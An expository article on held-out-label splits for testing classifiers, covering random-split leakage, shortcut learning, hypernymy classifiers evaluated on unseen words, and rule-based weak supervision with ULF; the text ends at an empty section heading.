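# Held-out-label splits: testing whether a classifier has learned structure or memorised triggers

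## What a held-out-label split measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A held-out-label split tests a classifier on categories that were left out of its training examples. For example, a malware detector might be trained on forty families of malicious software and tested on a forty-first. The more common test sets aside a random portion of all the examples. The detector has then been trained on every family in the test, and it can score close to 100% by recognising what it has already seen. Such recognition helps much less on a new family, so the held-out-label score better indicates how much the detector learned that applies beyond its training categories.

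### Labels, data and scores

A label is the category that a classifier assigns to an input. The labels in a dataset come from a labelling rule, which can be a keyword, a virus signature, a predicate (a yes-or-no condition that a program can check) or a written policy that human reviewers apply. Developers fit the classifier to one set of labelled examples, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. The *Cross-validation* guide for the software library scikit-learn explains that the two are kept apart because a model that only repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score on its training set but predict nothing useful about other data.

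Accuracy is the share of all test items that the classifier labels correctly. Google advises against using it when one class is much rarer than the other, as malicious files usually are. Recall and the false-positive rate are better measures for detectors. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. Recall means little alone, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an urgency classifier for patients' messages in Kinyarwanda that passed an acceptance test measuring only recall on critical cases, even though it also labelled almost every merely urgent case "critical".

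Most classifiers give each input a score and flag the inputs above some threshold, so both numbers change when the threshold does. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an example from Google, a spam filter with an AUC of 1 always ranks a spam email above a legitimate one, but which emails it flags still depends on the threshold. A detector may therefore rank a new kind of attack above most harmless traffic and still miss it, if the scores fall below a threshold that its developers chose using the old kinds.

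### Why a random split rewards memory

A random split divides the data into training and test sets by chance, so that every category appears in both. Real datasets contain many repeated entries, and copies of the same entry often end up in both sets. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this overlap in 1.26 million lines of purchase records published by the states of California and Washington. The task was to give each line, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT", a code from a standard list of commodities. Organisations buy the same things repeatedly, and after a random shuffle 60.7% of the California test rows and 61.2% of the Washington ones had the same text as a training row, ignoring differences in case, punctuation and spacing.

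Gupta then scored the repeated rows and the new rows separately. On the California data, at the finest level of the code list, naive Bayes (a simple classifier that works from word counts) got 56.0% of the repeated rows right and 31.9% of the new ones. Its overall score of 45.9% combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how well the classifier did on either. A fine-tuned transformer, a much larger model that uses a neural network, had a similar gap, with 54.0% right on repeated rows and 29.6% on new ones.

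Memorisation probably does not explain all of that difference. After a random shuffle, the test rows whose text does not appear in the training data mostly record rare purchases, which may be harder to code by any method. A cleaner comparison keeps all copies of a text on the same side of the split. Under that split, naive Bayes scored 40.8%, about 5 points below its random-split result. Nearest-neighbour retrieval fell further, from 43.0% to 34.5%, as expected of a method that copies the code of the most similar training line.

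The random split also hid which model was better. On the Washington data, retrieval scored 87.5% and the transformer 87.1%, a difference within statistical error, so a buyer who saw only those figures would have no reason to pay for the transformer. With the copies kept together, the transformer scored 83.0% and retrieval 79.5%. There is also some evidence from a product of Gupta's company, where the model handles only lines that no earlier coded line settles. In one month, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of its suggestions, very close to the 31.9% for new text. The match may be partly luck, because the sample was 1,084 suggestions from three organisations whose rates spanned about nine points.

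Purchase records require some matching of similar wording, but a benchmark called PATTERN can be solved by lookup alone. It tests graph neural networks, which work on nodes and the links between them. Each example plants a small pattern in a larger graph, and the network must mark the nodes that belong to the pattern. The larger graphs are always new, but training and test use the same 100 patterns. In *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) wrote a program that copies the patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for them, without fitting a model. It scored 96.6% on the official test, higher than any published network, but 50.6% on newly drawn patterns, about what a program would score by marking no nodes. They also retrained five published networks, and the two that scored best on the official test were the two worst on new patterns.

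### Shortcut learning

Memorised text and memorised patterns are the crudest case of a wider problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on images where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the position and ignores the shape, so it passes a test on similar images but drops to guessing once the shapes move. Similarly, photographs of cows mostly contain grass, and a classifier that has learned to detect grass fails on a cow at the beach.

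A trigger pattern is a surface feature, such as a word, a file path or a format, that goes with a label in the training data. It is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the collected data but not in new categories or sources. Features that still predict the label in categories outside the training set are transferable structure. A random split cannot separate the two, because shortcuts predict the label in both the training and test sets. For example, if cows usually appear on grass in the collected photos, they will usually appear on grass in both sets.

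*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, classes random splits as tests of generalisation within one distribution, and notes frequent reports that they give little information about harder forms of generalisation. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues had already argued in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that such splits give over-optimistic estimates. They also found that even splits built to be as hard as possible, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, often underestimated the error on new samples of the same kind of text. A classifier that scores low on a deliberately hard split may therefore perform even worse in use.

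### The split and its two forms

Each example has an input *x*, a label *y* and a category *c*. The evaluator divides the categories into two disjoint sets, *A* and *B*, trains the classifier on examples whose category is in *A*, and tests it on examples whose category is in *B*. Where rules produce the labels, *c* is the labelling rule. In tests of detectors, the evaluator usually divides only the malicious categories between *A* and *B*, and uses some harmless examples for training and others for testing.

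The withheld categories have to stay out of every step that fits something to data. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) used one yes-or-no classifier per hacking group to identify which group was behind a piece of malware. Deleting the withheld group's classifier would not have removed its influence, because all the other classifiers had used that group's samples as negative examples, so the researchers retrained the whole set. The evaluator must also withhold the part of the input that determines the label. Bayizere built a million patient messages by adding varied openings and endings to 184 symptom phrases, and tested on a "family holdout", but every message in that holdout contained a symptom phrase that also occurred in training.

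A model has been exposed to a test category if examples or labels from that category appeared in its training data, in the data used earlier to pretrain a language model, or in material it retrieves while running. The formal definition above covers only training, and a large pretrained model may have been exposed to the category elsewhere.

One form of the split tests a classifier on new categories that fall under labels it was trained on. A new malware family, for example, is still "malicious", so an ordinary classifier can label it correctly. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) built image tests of this kind in *BREEDS*. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into broader classes, and divided the members of each broad class at random between training and test. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog.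 Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. Human annotators, who saw the training images in unnamed groups and sorted the new images into them, lost only a little. Their task was easier because they chose between two groups at a time, but their results show that the images contain enough information to sort the new classes.

In *Escalate or Close*, a recent web security study, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on six families of web attack and tested them on a seventh, which they also kept out of score recalibration and threshold selection. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder it should stay in. With this family held out, ModernBERT, a fine-tuned language model, passed on between 50% and 81% of path traversal attacks for closer inspection, depending on the training run, and at most about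 5% of harmless traffic. When path traversal was among the training families, the model passed on nearly all of the same attacks.

Their data also contained a shortcut that withholding a family would not have exposed. A held-out-label split catches only shortcuts that disappear with the withheld category, and every attack in the public collection, whatever its family, uses the same form of request. A classifier given only that form separated attacks from real traffic with an AUC of 1.000. After the researchers inserted the attacks into real requests, the same classifier's AUC was 0.496.

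In the other form, the label itself is new. A classifier that has learned to output "horse", "cow" and "sheep" has no output for "zebra", so it must score zero on zebras. Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) confirm this in *STUN-Bench* for programs that choose among software tools. Such a zero doesn't show what the classifier learned, so the evaluator has to supply a description of the new category to make the test meaningful. Researchers call this zero-shot learning. *Practical Aspects of Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) states formally that when training and test have no classes in common, the task is infeasible unless some further information relates the new labels to the old. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) uses a list of human-defined attributes for each class. If the classifier has learned to detect stripes and hooves separately, a description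 that combines them can pick out a zebra.

Giving a classifier a description of a new label makes it possible for the classifier to use that label correctly, but doesn't ensure that it will. *WeaveAgent* (2026) tested a system that sends questions about satellite images to suitable tools, and included one tool that was absent from training, with its description, alongside the familiar ones. Of the 62 questions that called for the new tool, three trained versions of the system sent none to it and most to a familiar tool. A classifier that has no output for a new label can still be useful if it can decline to choose a known one. For example, "none of these" is the right answer for malware from an unknown hacking group, but a model that must always name a known group cannot give that answer.

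### A worked example

A simple model shows how memory and transferable structure combine in the two scores. Suppose that a detector flags a malicious item for either of two reasons. The item may contain a trigger pattern that the detector remembers from training, which happens for a share *m* of the malicious items in a random test set. Or learned structure may catch it, with probability *s*, whether or not the trigger is there. The detector misses an item only if both fail, which has probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*). Its recall on the random split is therefore

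1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

Now test it on a withheld category that contains none of the remembered triggers. Only structure can help, and recall is *s*. The split gap, the random-split score minus the held-out score, comes to

*m* + (1 − *m*)*s* − *s* = *m*(1 − *s*).

| *m* | *s* | Random-split recall | Held-out recall | Split gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
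| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With *m* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.4, a detector scores 0.94 on the random split even though it misses most of a new family. Doubling *s* to 0.8 makes it twice as good on new families but raises the random-split score by only 0.04, because any gain in *s* is multiplied by 1 − *m*. When triggers are common, a random split barely measures how well a detector handles new categories, which is one way two quite different models can get similar scores.

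The last two rows of the table have the same gap of 0.09, but one detector catches nine in ten items of a new family and the other catches one in ten. A small gap can mean that a detector generalises well or that its recall was low even on the families it was trained on, so an evaluator has to report both scores. Together they also determine *m*, which equals the gap divided by one minus the held-out recall: 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 for the good detector and 0.09/0.90 = 0.1 for the poor one. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi likewise recommend reporting the official PATTERN score alongside the score on unseen patterns for the same trained network.

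The arithmetic assumes that structure works equally well on items with and without a trigger, and that the new category is no harder than the old ones in other ways. Real categories differ in difficulty and in other respects, so the gap is not a direct measure of memorisation.

### Neighbouring tests

Several other tests are also harder than a random split, and evaluators sometimes treat them as interchangeable. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, argues that evaluators should choose among them based on the conditions in which the model will be used.

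A split by time puts earlier records in the training set and later ones in the test set. Categories and individuals from the training set still appear in the test set. In Hendel's data, 95% of hard drives and 75% of loans had records in both.

A split by source or group withholds a whole hospital, supplier or dataset, but the remaining sources may still contain the same categories. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares this kind of split with a held-out-label split for a classifier of malicious prompts. The classifier's accuracy on openly harmful requests was 71.1% with one dataset withheld at a time and 44.6% with the entire category withheld.

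Duplicate removal takes out copies, and stricter versions also take out close relatives, but neither changes which categories appear in training and test. Duplicate removal can still change a conclusion. *Refnd* (2026) compared a neural network with a linear model at predicting how strongly short proteins act against microbes. On a random split, the neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measurements, compared with 0.599 for the linear model. When the split limited the similarity between training and test data, both correlations were about 0.51.

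Adversarial testing looks for inputs that defeat one particular model, whereas a withheld category exists independently of the model being tested. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Jev, a commercial model they used without training it themselves. Jev sent at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family for inspection. But when a search edited the attacks, guided by Jev's probabilities, 43% of them got through within 300 attempts. Jev's answers vary, however, and it caught those same requests in 60% of repeat calls.

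## Word-relation classifiers tested on new words

A cat is a kind of animal, so linguists call "animal" a hypernym of "cat". *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual definition, that *y* is a hypernym of *x* if every *x* is a *y*. To answer "Which mammal has a strong bite?", a question-answering program needs the information that a jaguar is a mammal and a crocodile is not. Databases such as WordNet list many of these pairs but lack many names and newer terms, so researchers trained classifiers to judge pairs the databases leave out. Later tests on new words showed that many of these classifiers had learned something other than the relation.

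### How the classifiers work

A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words appear near a given word in a large body of text. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. To classify a pair such as (cat, animal), a developer typically joins the two vectors end to end (concatenation) or subtracts one from the other, then trains a standard classifier on pairs labelled "yes" or "no".

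Researchers had reported good results with these classifiers, and Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) investigated why in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They made nine sets of word vectors from Wikipedia and trained classifiers on five public datasets. In two of these, BLESS and Baroni 2012, the true pairs are all hypernym pairs. In the other three, they also include looser inferences, such as from "coat" to "warmth". The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true.

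### Memorising the second word

If most of the training pairs ending in "animal" are true, a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation. To measure it, they trained a baseline whose only input is the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning. They then gave the classifier the word vectors as well and compared the scores on a random split.

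Levy and colleagues also made a lexical split, which is a held-out-label split where the withheld categories are words. They divided the vocabulary at random into training words and test words, and kept only the pairs with both words on the same side. If each side gets half of the words, about half of the pairs have one word on each side, so they had to discard about half of each dataset. The test words were new only to the classifier, since their vectors still came from Wikipedia.

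| Dataset | Pairs | Random split: identity of second word | Random split: vectors added | Lexical split: best classifier | Lexical split: vector of second word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
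| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

On the three largest datasets, the vectors added less than 10 points to the baseline, and on BLESS they added nothing. BLESS also has by far the largest split gap, about 30 points. It is unusually easy to memorise because it has few hypernyms and repeats them often. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) counted only 129 different hypernyms among the 1,185 true pairs in a 90% sample of BLESS.

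The other four datasets have gaps of only 3 to 5 points, but this is not because their classifiers generalised well. If the lexical split kept the original share of true pairs, a program that accepted every pair would score about 0.46 on the Kotlerman data and 0.70 on the Turney data. Both scores are slightly higher than the best trained classifier achieved.

In four of the five datasets, a classifier given only the second word came within 5 points of the best one, even though all the words were new (last column of the table). The exception is Baroni 2012, whose makers created the false pairs by reshuffling the true ones. The same second words therefore appear in both true and false pairs, so a classifier needs the first word to do well.

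### Mismatched pairs

If the classifiers could not have memorised the test words, they must have been using some property of the second word that carries over to new words. Levy and colleagues proposed that the classifiers were detecting whether the second word is a typical category word. Among the features with the most weight, they found neighbouring words such as "any", "every", "kinds", "other" and "such", which often appear next to category words, as in "animals such as cats". New category words have similar neighbours, so a lexical split does not remove this shortcut.

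To test the idea, they recombined the words from the true pairs in each test set into pairs that were not in the set, such as (banana, animal). Nearly all of these should be false. A classifier that had learned the relation would accept most of the true pairs and few of the mismatched ones. But across all the datasets and types of classifier, the false-positive rate on mismatched pairs was about 0.935 times the recall on true pairs, so a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

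Part of the explanation is mathematical. A support vector machine, one of the two types of classifier in the study, scores a new pair (*x*, *y*) by comparing it with training pairs (*x′*, *y′*). The function that makes the comparison is called a kernel. For concatenated vectors, the linear kernel is

*K* = *x* · *x′* + *y* · *y′*.

It compares the first words with each other and the second words with each other. The term *x* · *y*, which would measure how similar the two words in the new pair are, does not appear. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of these comparisons, so it always separates into one part for each word:

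score(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*).

It follows that

score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(banana, animal).

If both pairs on the left score above the acceptance threshold, at least one pair on the right must too, so no choice of weights can classify all four correctly. Subtracting the vectors does not help, because a linear score of *y* − *x* is also a sum of one term for *x* and one for *y*.

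A quadratic kernel can represent the similarity between two words, because it multiplies the numbers in one word's vector by those in the other's. Levy and colleagues' claim that polynomial kernels have the same flaw therefore seems too strong. The classifiers with quadratic kernels still made the same errors, which suggests that the training data also did little to make them use the first word.

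Two kernels that use *x* · *y*, one new and one existing, lowered the ratio from 0.935 to 0.618. The new kernel raised the best lexical-split score on Baroni 2012 from 0.769 with a linear kernel to 0.859, but on the Turney data it lowered the score from 0.696 to 0.641. Levy and colleagues suspected that vectors for single words lack the necessary information. When "animals such as cats" appears in a text, the vector for "animals" records that "such" came after it and the vector for "cats" records that "such" came before it, but neither records that "animals" and "cats" occurred together.

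### Adding the text that connects the words

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, tried to supply the missing information. Their system, HypeNET, uses a neural network to process the grammatical paths that connect the two words in Wikipedia sentences, such as "*x* is a *y*". It can also use the two words' vectors. They tested it on 70,679 pairs with a random split and on the 28,295 pairs that remained after a lexical split.

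| Method | Random split (F1) | Lexical split (F1) | Split gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact paths, logistic regression | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.033 |
| Word vectors, best classifier | 0.746 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 | 0.101 |
| HypeNET, paths and vectors | 0.901 | 0.700 | 0.201 |
| SLQS, no trained classifier | 0.589 | 0.464 | 0.125 |

The full system did best on both splits but also had the largest gap, mainly because its recall fell from 0.890 to 0.617. Memorisation cannot account for all the gaps in the table. SLQS, a formula that compares how general the two words are, has no training pairs to memorise, since the researchers used only a small validation set to tune its settings. It still lost 12.5 points, so the pairs in the lexical split were probably harder. The lexical split also had a smaller training set, with 20,335 pairs instead of 49,475.

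Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan attribute HypeNET's own drop to over-generalisation. It learned specific paths with the random split, such as "*x* is a *y* published", which suits magazines, but only the general "*x* is *y*" with the lexical split, which also matches sentences like "chocolate is a big problem".

Levy and colleagues had taken their validation set, the examples that developers use to choose a model's settings, from the training portion, so the two sets shared words. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that this favours settings that help the model memorise, which then do worse on the new words in the test set. They therefore also gave the training, validation and test sets separate vocabularies.

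### When a random split is the realistic test

A lexical split can also be too strict. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan argue that in common applications, a classifier has usually seen at least one of the two words before. For example, someone adding new species to a database already has the word "animal" in it. A classifier trained on a random split can learn that "animal" is often a hypernym, which is useful here. They suspect that pairs in which both words are unseen are too rare in practice to justify training under such a restriction. HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs with human ratings, comes with both random and lexical splits.

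How much this knowledge helps depends on which pairs the classifier is given. In the HypeNET data, even the false pairs are related in some other way, such as a city and its country. If an application also includes unrelated pairs like (banana, animal), a classifier that favours "animal" will produce many false positives.

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested the two situations separately in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained a small neural network on word vectors from BERT, an early language model. Both tests used narrower words that had not appeared in training, but only the first used hypernyms that had. Half of the pairs were false, and these used hypernyms from the same broad group, so accepting every hypernym seen in training would give an accuracy of 50%. The network scored above 90% in the first test and below 60% in the second,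 according to a summary by Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*.

The network had apparently learned what members of particular categories look like, and could recognise new members. This is enough for an application with a fixed list of categories, and a random split tests it reasonably well. But a classifier that had learned what "a kind of" means should also have worked on new categories.

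### Why some methods lost less

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg repeated the lexical-split test on four datasets, with much larger training sets than Levy and colleagues had used. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs and trained on roughly 90% of the rest. Performance did not fall dramatically, and they suggest that Levy and colleagues saw larger drops because their training sets were small.

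These classifiers still hadn't learned the relation. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg think the classifiers had learned which regions of the vector space contain category words. In BLESS, for example, "device" was a training word and "appliance" was a test word, and the two have similar vectors. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took a classifier that separated true pairs from random ones almost perfectly on a random split of BLESS, and added 139 mismatched pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), to its test set. It accepted 121 of them. Its average precision, which measures how highly the true pairs are ranked, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The average precision of an untrained measure that compares the contexts of the two words rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882.

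To avoid such errors, a classifier needs information about the two words together, and false training pairs that it cannot reject by looking at one word. Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, added information about the pair by multiplying the two words' vectors number by number. The products add up to *x* · *y*, the term missing from the linear kernel. The benefit was clearest on ROOT09, a dataset that already includes mismatched pairs as false examples. Without the products, the best linear classifier had an F1 of 0.659 on a random split and 0.660 on a lexical split. With them, the scores were 0.846 and 0.779. The classifier with the products scored about 7 points lower on the lexical split, while the one without them showed no drop because it had gained nothing from memorising words.

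The products mostly help to separate related words from unrelated ones. In BLESS, the average cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two vectors are) was 0.141 for random pairs and between 0.279 and 0.426 for related pairs, depending on the relation. A classifier can use this difference to reject (banana, animal), but it needs other evidence to tell whether one word names a kind of the other or a part of it. Vu and Shwartz also recommend a stricter test that withholds a whole topic from training, so the test words are less likely to have close neighbours in the training set.

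The choice of false pairs also matters when the vocabularies are separate. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, a 2015 study of vector differences, added more and more random word pairs to such a test. The precision of an ordinary classifier fell quickly, but the precision of one trained with random pairs as negatives fell only slightly.

Yin and Roth (2018), in *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection*, gave a neural network each word's dictionary definition along with its vector. On pairs from WordNet, its F1 was 0.902 on a random split and 0.881 on a lexical split. The F1 of a classifier given only the vectors fell from 0.734 on the random split to 0.619 on the lexical split, both measured on development data.

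The gap is small partly because of how dictionaries define words. WordNet supplied both the labels and the definitions, and its definition of "cat" begins "feline mammal", which nearly states the answer for (cat, mammal). The network also accepted (Aurangabad, India) because the definition described Aurangabad as a city in India, and rejected the pair once the researchers deleted "in India". When they trained and tested the network on the HypeNET data, which has many names of places and companies, the gap was much larger, with scores of 0.913 and 0.773.

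### Retests with language models

Cao and colleagues recently repeated the lexical split with vectors from three newer language models. They kept all forms of a word on the same side, so "body" could not be in training if "bodies" was in the test. Their classifier chose among six relations and "unrelated", and it multiplied the numbers in the two vectors so that it could represent how the words interact. For hypernyms, its F1 exceeded that of a classifier trained on random vectors by 0.25 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.23 with ModernBERT and 0.19 with LLaDA, compared with 0.12 for older word vectors that ignore context. The newer vectors are better, but a simple classifier still cannot reliably identify the relation from them when the words are new.

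A language model can often tell whether one thing is a kind of another when asked directly. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model, prompts such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" Its answers had an AUC of 0.97 before any training on the task. They then trained it to make these answers agree with how readily it completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The correlation between the two was 0.942 on a random split and 0.933 when both words were absent from this training. These correlations measure consistency, so they could be high even if the answers were wrong. The model had also probably read most of the test words many times during pretraining, so they were new only to the extra training.

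## Labels written by rules, with some of the rules withheld

Many datasets get their labels from a limited number of rules, so an evaluator can withhold a rule and every example it labelled, much as researchers withheld words in the word-relation tests. Developers write such rules because labelling by hand is slow and expensive. The rules can be keywords, regular expressions (patterns for matching text) or rough heuristics. Researchers call the rules "labelling functions" and the approach "weak supervision".

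*ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) uses a set of YouTube comments with ten labelling functions, which are rules that vote on a comment's label. A comment that contains "my" or "subscribe" gets a vote for spam, and one that contains "song" gets a vote for legitimate. Each comment receives the label with more votes, and ties are broken at random. Eighty-seven percent of the comments match at least one rule, and the votes alone give the right label about 81% of the time.

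### Circular scores

If the same rules label the training and test data, a classifier can get a perfect score by learning the rules. A classifier that detects "subscribe" will match every label that the "subscribe" rule produced, including the wrong ones. This shortcut, like others, also works on a random split.

In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) trained neural networks to find older patents relevant to a new one. The dataset's makers had defined "relevant" by three facts: whether the inventor cited the older patent, whether the patent examiner cited it, and whether the two patents cover the same invention. A network given these facts and two measures of text similarity had an F1 of 100% on new queries. When the researchers set the three facts to zero in the test data, its F1 fell to 0%. A network trained without the three facts scored 75.9%, so the text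 measures were useful, but the first network had ignored them.

The same problem affects medical research. Doctors diagnose sepsis partly from scores for six organs, and the liver score depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. Hagmann and Riezler trained a network on 45 clinical measurements, including bilirubin, and it predicted the liver score with 98.1% accuracy. A simpler model could reproduce the network's predictions almost exactly from bilirubin alone. Hagmann and Riezler also cite a review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis, 21 of which took their labels from the official definition. They note that the datasets contain the measurements that the definition uses.

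Labels from another source can reveal the problem. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, trained classifiers on the subject labels that a US government archive routinely assigns to scientific reports. For broad subjects, the F1 was about 0.64 when tested against more of the archive's labels, but 0.37 when tested against 1,000 records that Vasquez had checked by hand. For narrower subjects, it fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but the second test also used a stricter scoring method, so the change of labels does not explain the whole drop.

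### How ULF corrects a rule

ULF looks for bad rules by training classifiers without some of the data and comparing their predictions with the rules' labels. It stores the rules in two tables. *Z* has a row for each comment and a column for each rule, with a 1 wherever the rule matches. *T* has a row for each rule and a column for each class, with a 1 for the class that the rule assigns. The product *ZT* gives the number of votes each comment has for each class. If the only rules were "my", "song" and "subscribe", the comment "My favourite song" would have one vote for spam and one for legitimate, so its label would be chosen at random.

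ULF then divides the comments into parts called folds. It trains a classifier on all the folds but one, predicts the labels in the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn. It keeps only confident predictions, where the probability of the predicted class is above the average for comments that began with that label. For each rule, it works out what share of the confident predictions on matching comments fell into each class. These shares form a table *Q*, and the corrected rules are

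*T*\* = *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

where *p* sets how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the predictions put 60% of the "my" comments in spam and 90% of the "song" comments in legitimate. A match with "my" then adds 0.8 to spam and 0.2 to legitimate, and a match with "song" adds 0.05 to spam and 0.95 to legitimate. "My favourite song" gets 0.85 for spam and 1.15 for legitimate, which breaks the tie. In the real data, ULF turned a 2–2 tie on a comment advertising a singer's channel into 2.42 for spam and 1.58 for legitimate, which agrees with the human label. ULF can repeat the cycle before it trains a classifier on the corrected labels.

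### Three ways to make the folds

The folds determine what the classifier can learn about a rule before it predicts labels for the comments that rule matches. Sedova and Roth compared folds made at random, by rule, and by the full set of rules that match a comment, which they call its signature. The table shows where five invented comments would go if "my", "song" and "subscribe" were the only rules.

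| Comment | Matching rules | Random folds (one possible draw) | By rule: "my" withheld | By matching set: {my} withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit my channel | my | Held out | Held out | Held out |
| My new video is up | my | Training | Held out | Held out |
| My favourite song | my, song | Training | Held out | Training |
| Great song | song | Held out | Training | Training |
| Subscribe for daily videos | subscribe | Training | Training | Training |

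With random folds, the classifier trains on other comments that contain "my", most of which the rule labelled spam, so it may simply repeat the rule's mistakes. With folds made by rule, no training comment contains "my", and a classifier that uses word counts must rely on other words, such as "channel". Only this design is a held-out-label split. With folds made by matching set, "My favourite song" stays in training because its set is {my, song}, so the "my" rule still affects the classifier through that comment's label.

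When folds are made by rule, a comment that matches two rules also counts twice in the correction. "My favourite song" is held out once when "my" is withheld and again when "song" is withheld. Every comment counts once if the folds are made by matching set instead.

Sedova and Roth tested the three designs on four datasets with logistic regression, a simple classifier. The datasets were the YouTube comments, text messages to sort into spam and legitimate, questions to sort by type, and news sentences to sort by whether they state that two people are married. The scores are accuracy for the comments and questions and F1 for the other two.

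| Folds | YouTube comments | Marriages | Questions | Text messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.8 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| By rule | 90.8 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| By matching set | 94.6 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 88.6 | 72.8 |
| No correction, majority vote | 90.7 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 90.8 | 65.8 |

Folds made by matching set did better than the other folds on all four datasets, although on the text messages it was better not to correct the rules. In tests with larger pretrained language models on six datasets, ULF averaged 68.4, compared with 61.4 for uncorrected votes and 66.8 for the best competing method.

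Sedova and Roth suggest that folds made by rule did worse because many examples match several rules and therefore count several times. This explanation doesn't fit the text messages, which account for most of the shortfall. Messages that match at least one rule match only about 1.25 on average. Questions match about two, yet they scored only 2.5 points lower with folds made by rule than with random folds. Perhaps the classifiers did badly on messages that matched the withheld rules, and their errors then went into the corrected rules.

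The table cannot settle this, because none of its figures is a score on a withheld rule. ULF withholds rules to correct labels, not to evaluate a classifier, and the figures are for the final classifier, which is trained on the corrected labels from all the rules.

### A wrong rule or a failed classifier

ULF treats a classifier's disagreement with a withheld rule as evidence against the rule, while an evaluator who uses the rule as a test treats it as evidence against the classifier. Either interpretation can be correct. ULF changed the label of "Nice song. See my new track." from legitimate to spam, which matches the human label. It made the same change to a birthday greeting for the singer Katy Perry that contained a link, but the human label there is legitimate.

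The rate of agreement doesn't reveal which is at fault. Suppose that there are two classes, that the withheld rule labels a share *r* of its examples correctly, that the classifier labels a share *c* of them correctly, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

Swapping *r* and *c* doesn't change the agreement rate. A rule and a classifier agree on 74% of the examples if the rule is 90% accurate and the classifier is 80% accurate, or the reverse.

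A person can tell the two cases apart by labelling a sample of the disagreements. The rule would be right in about 69% of them in the first case and about 31% in the second. To estimate *r* and *c*, the person must also label a sample of the agreements, since the rule and the classifier can make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely if the training rules have a flaw in common with the withheld one.

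A check of rule-written labels against human ones can be small. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) uses a fixed rule to find edits that developers made to security rules in order to suppress false alarms. Its author revised the definitions twice after seeing results that looked wrong, then labelled 120 edits by hand, half of which the rule had flagged. Only one person did the labelling, so agreement between labellers was not measured. A few human labels can also improve the rules directly. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020) combines them with rules and ignores a rule's label where the rule seems to overgeneralise.

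### Detectors trained on alerts from signatures

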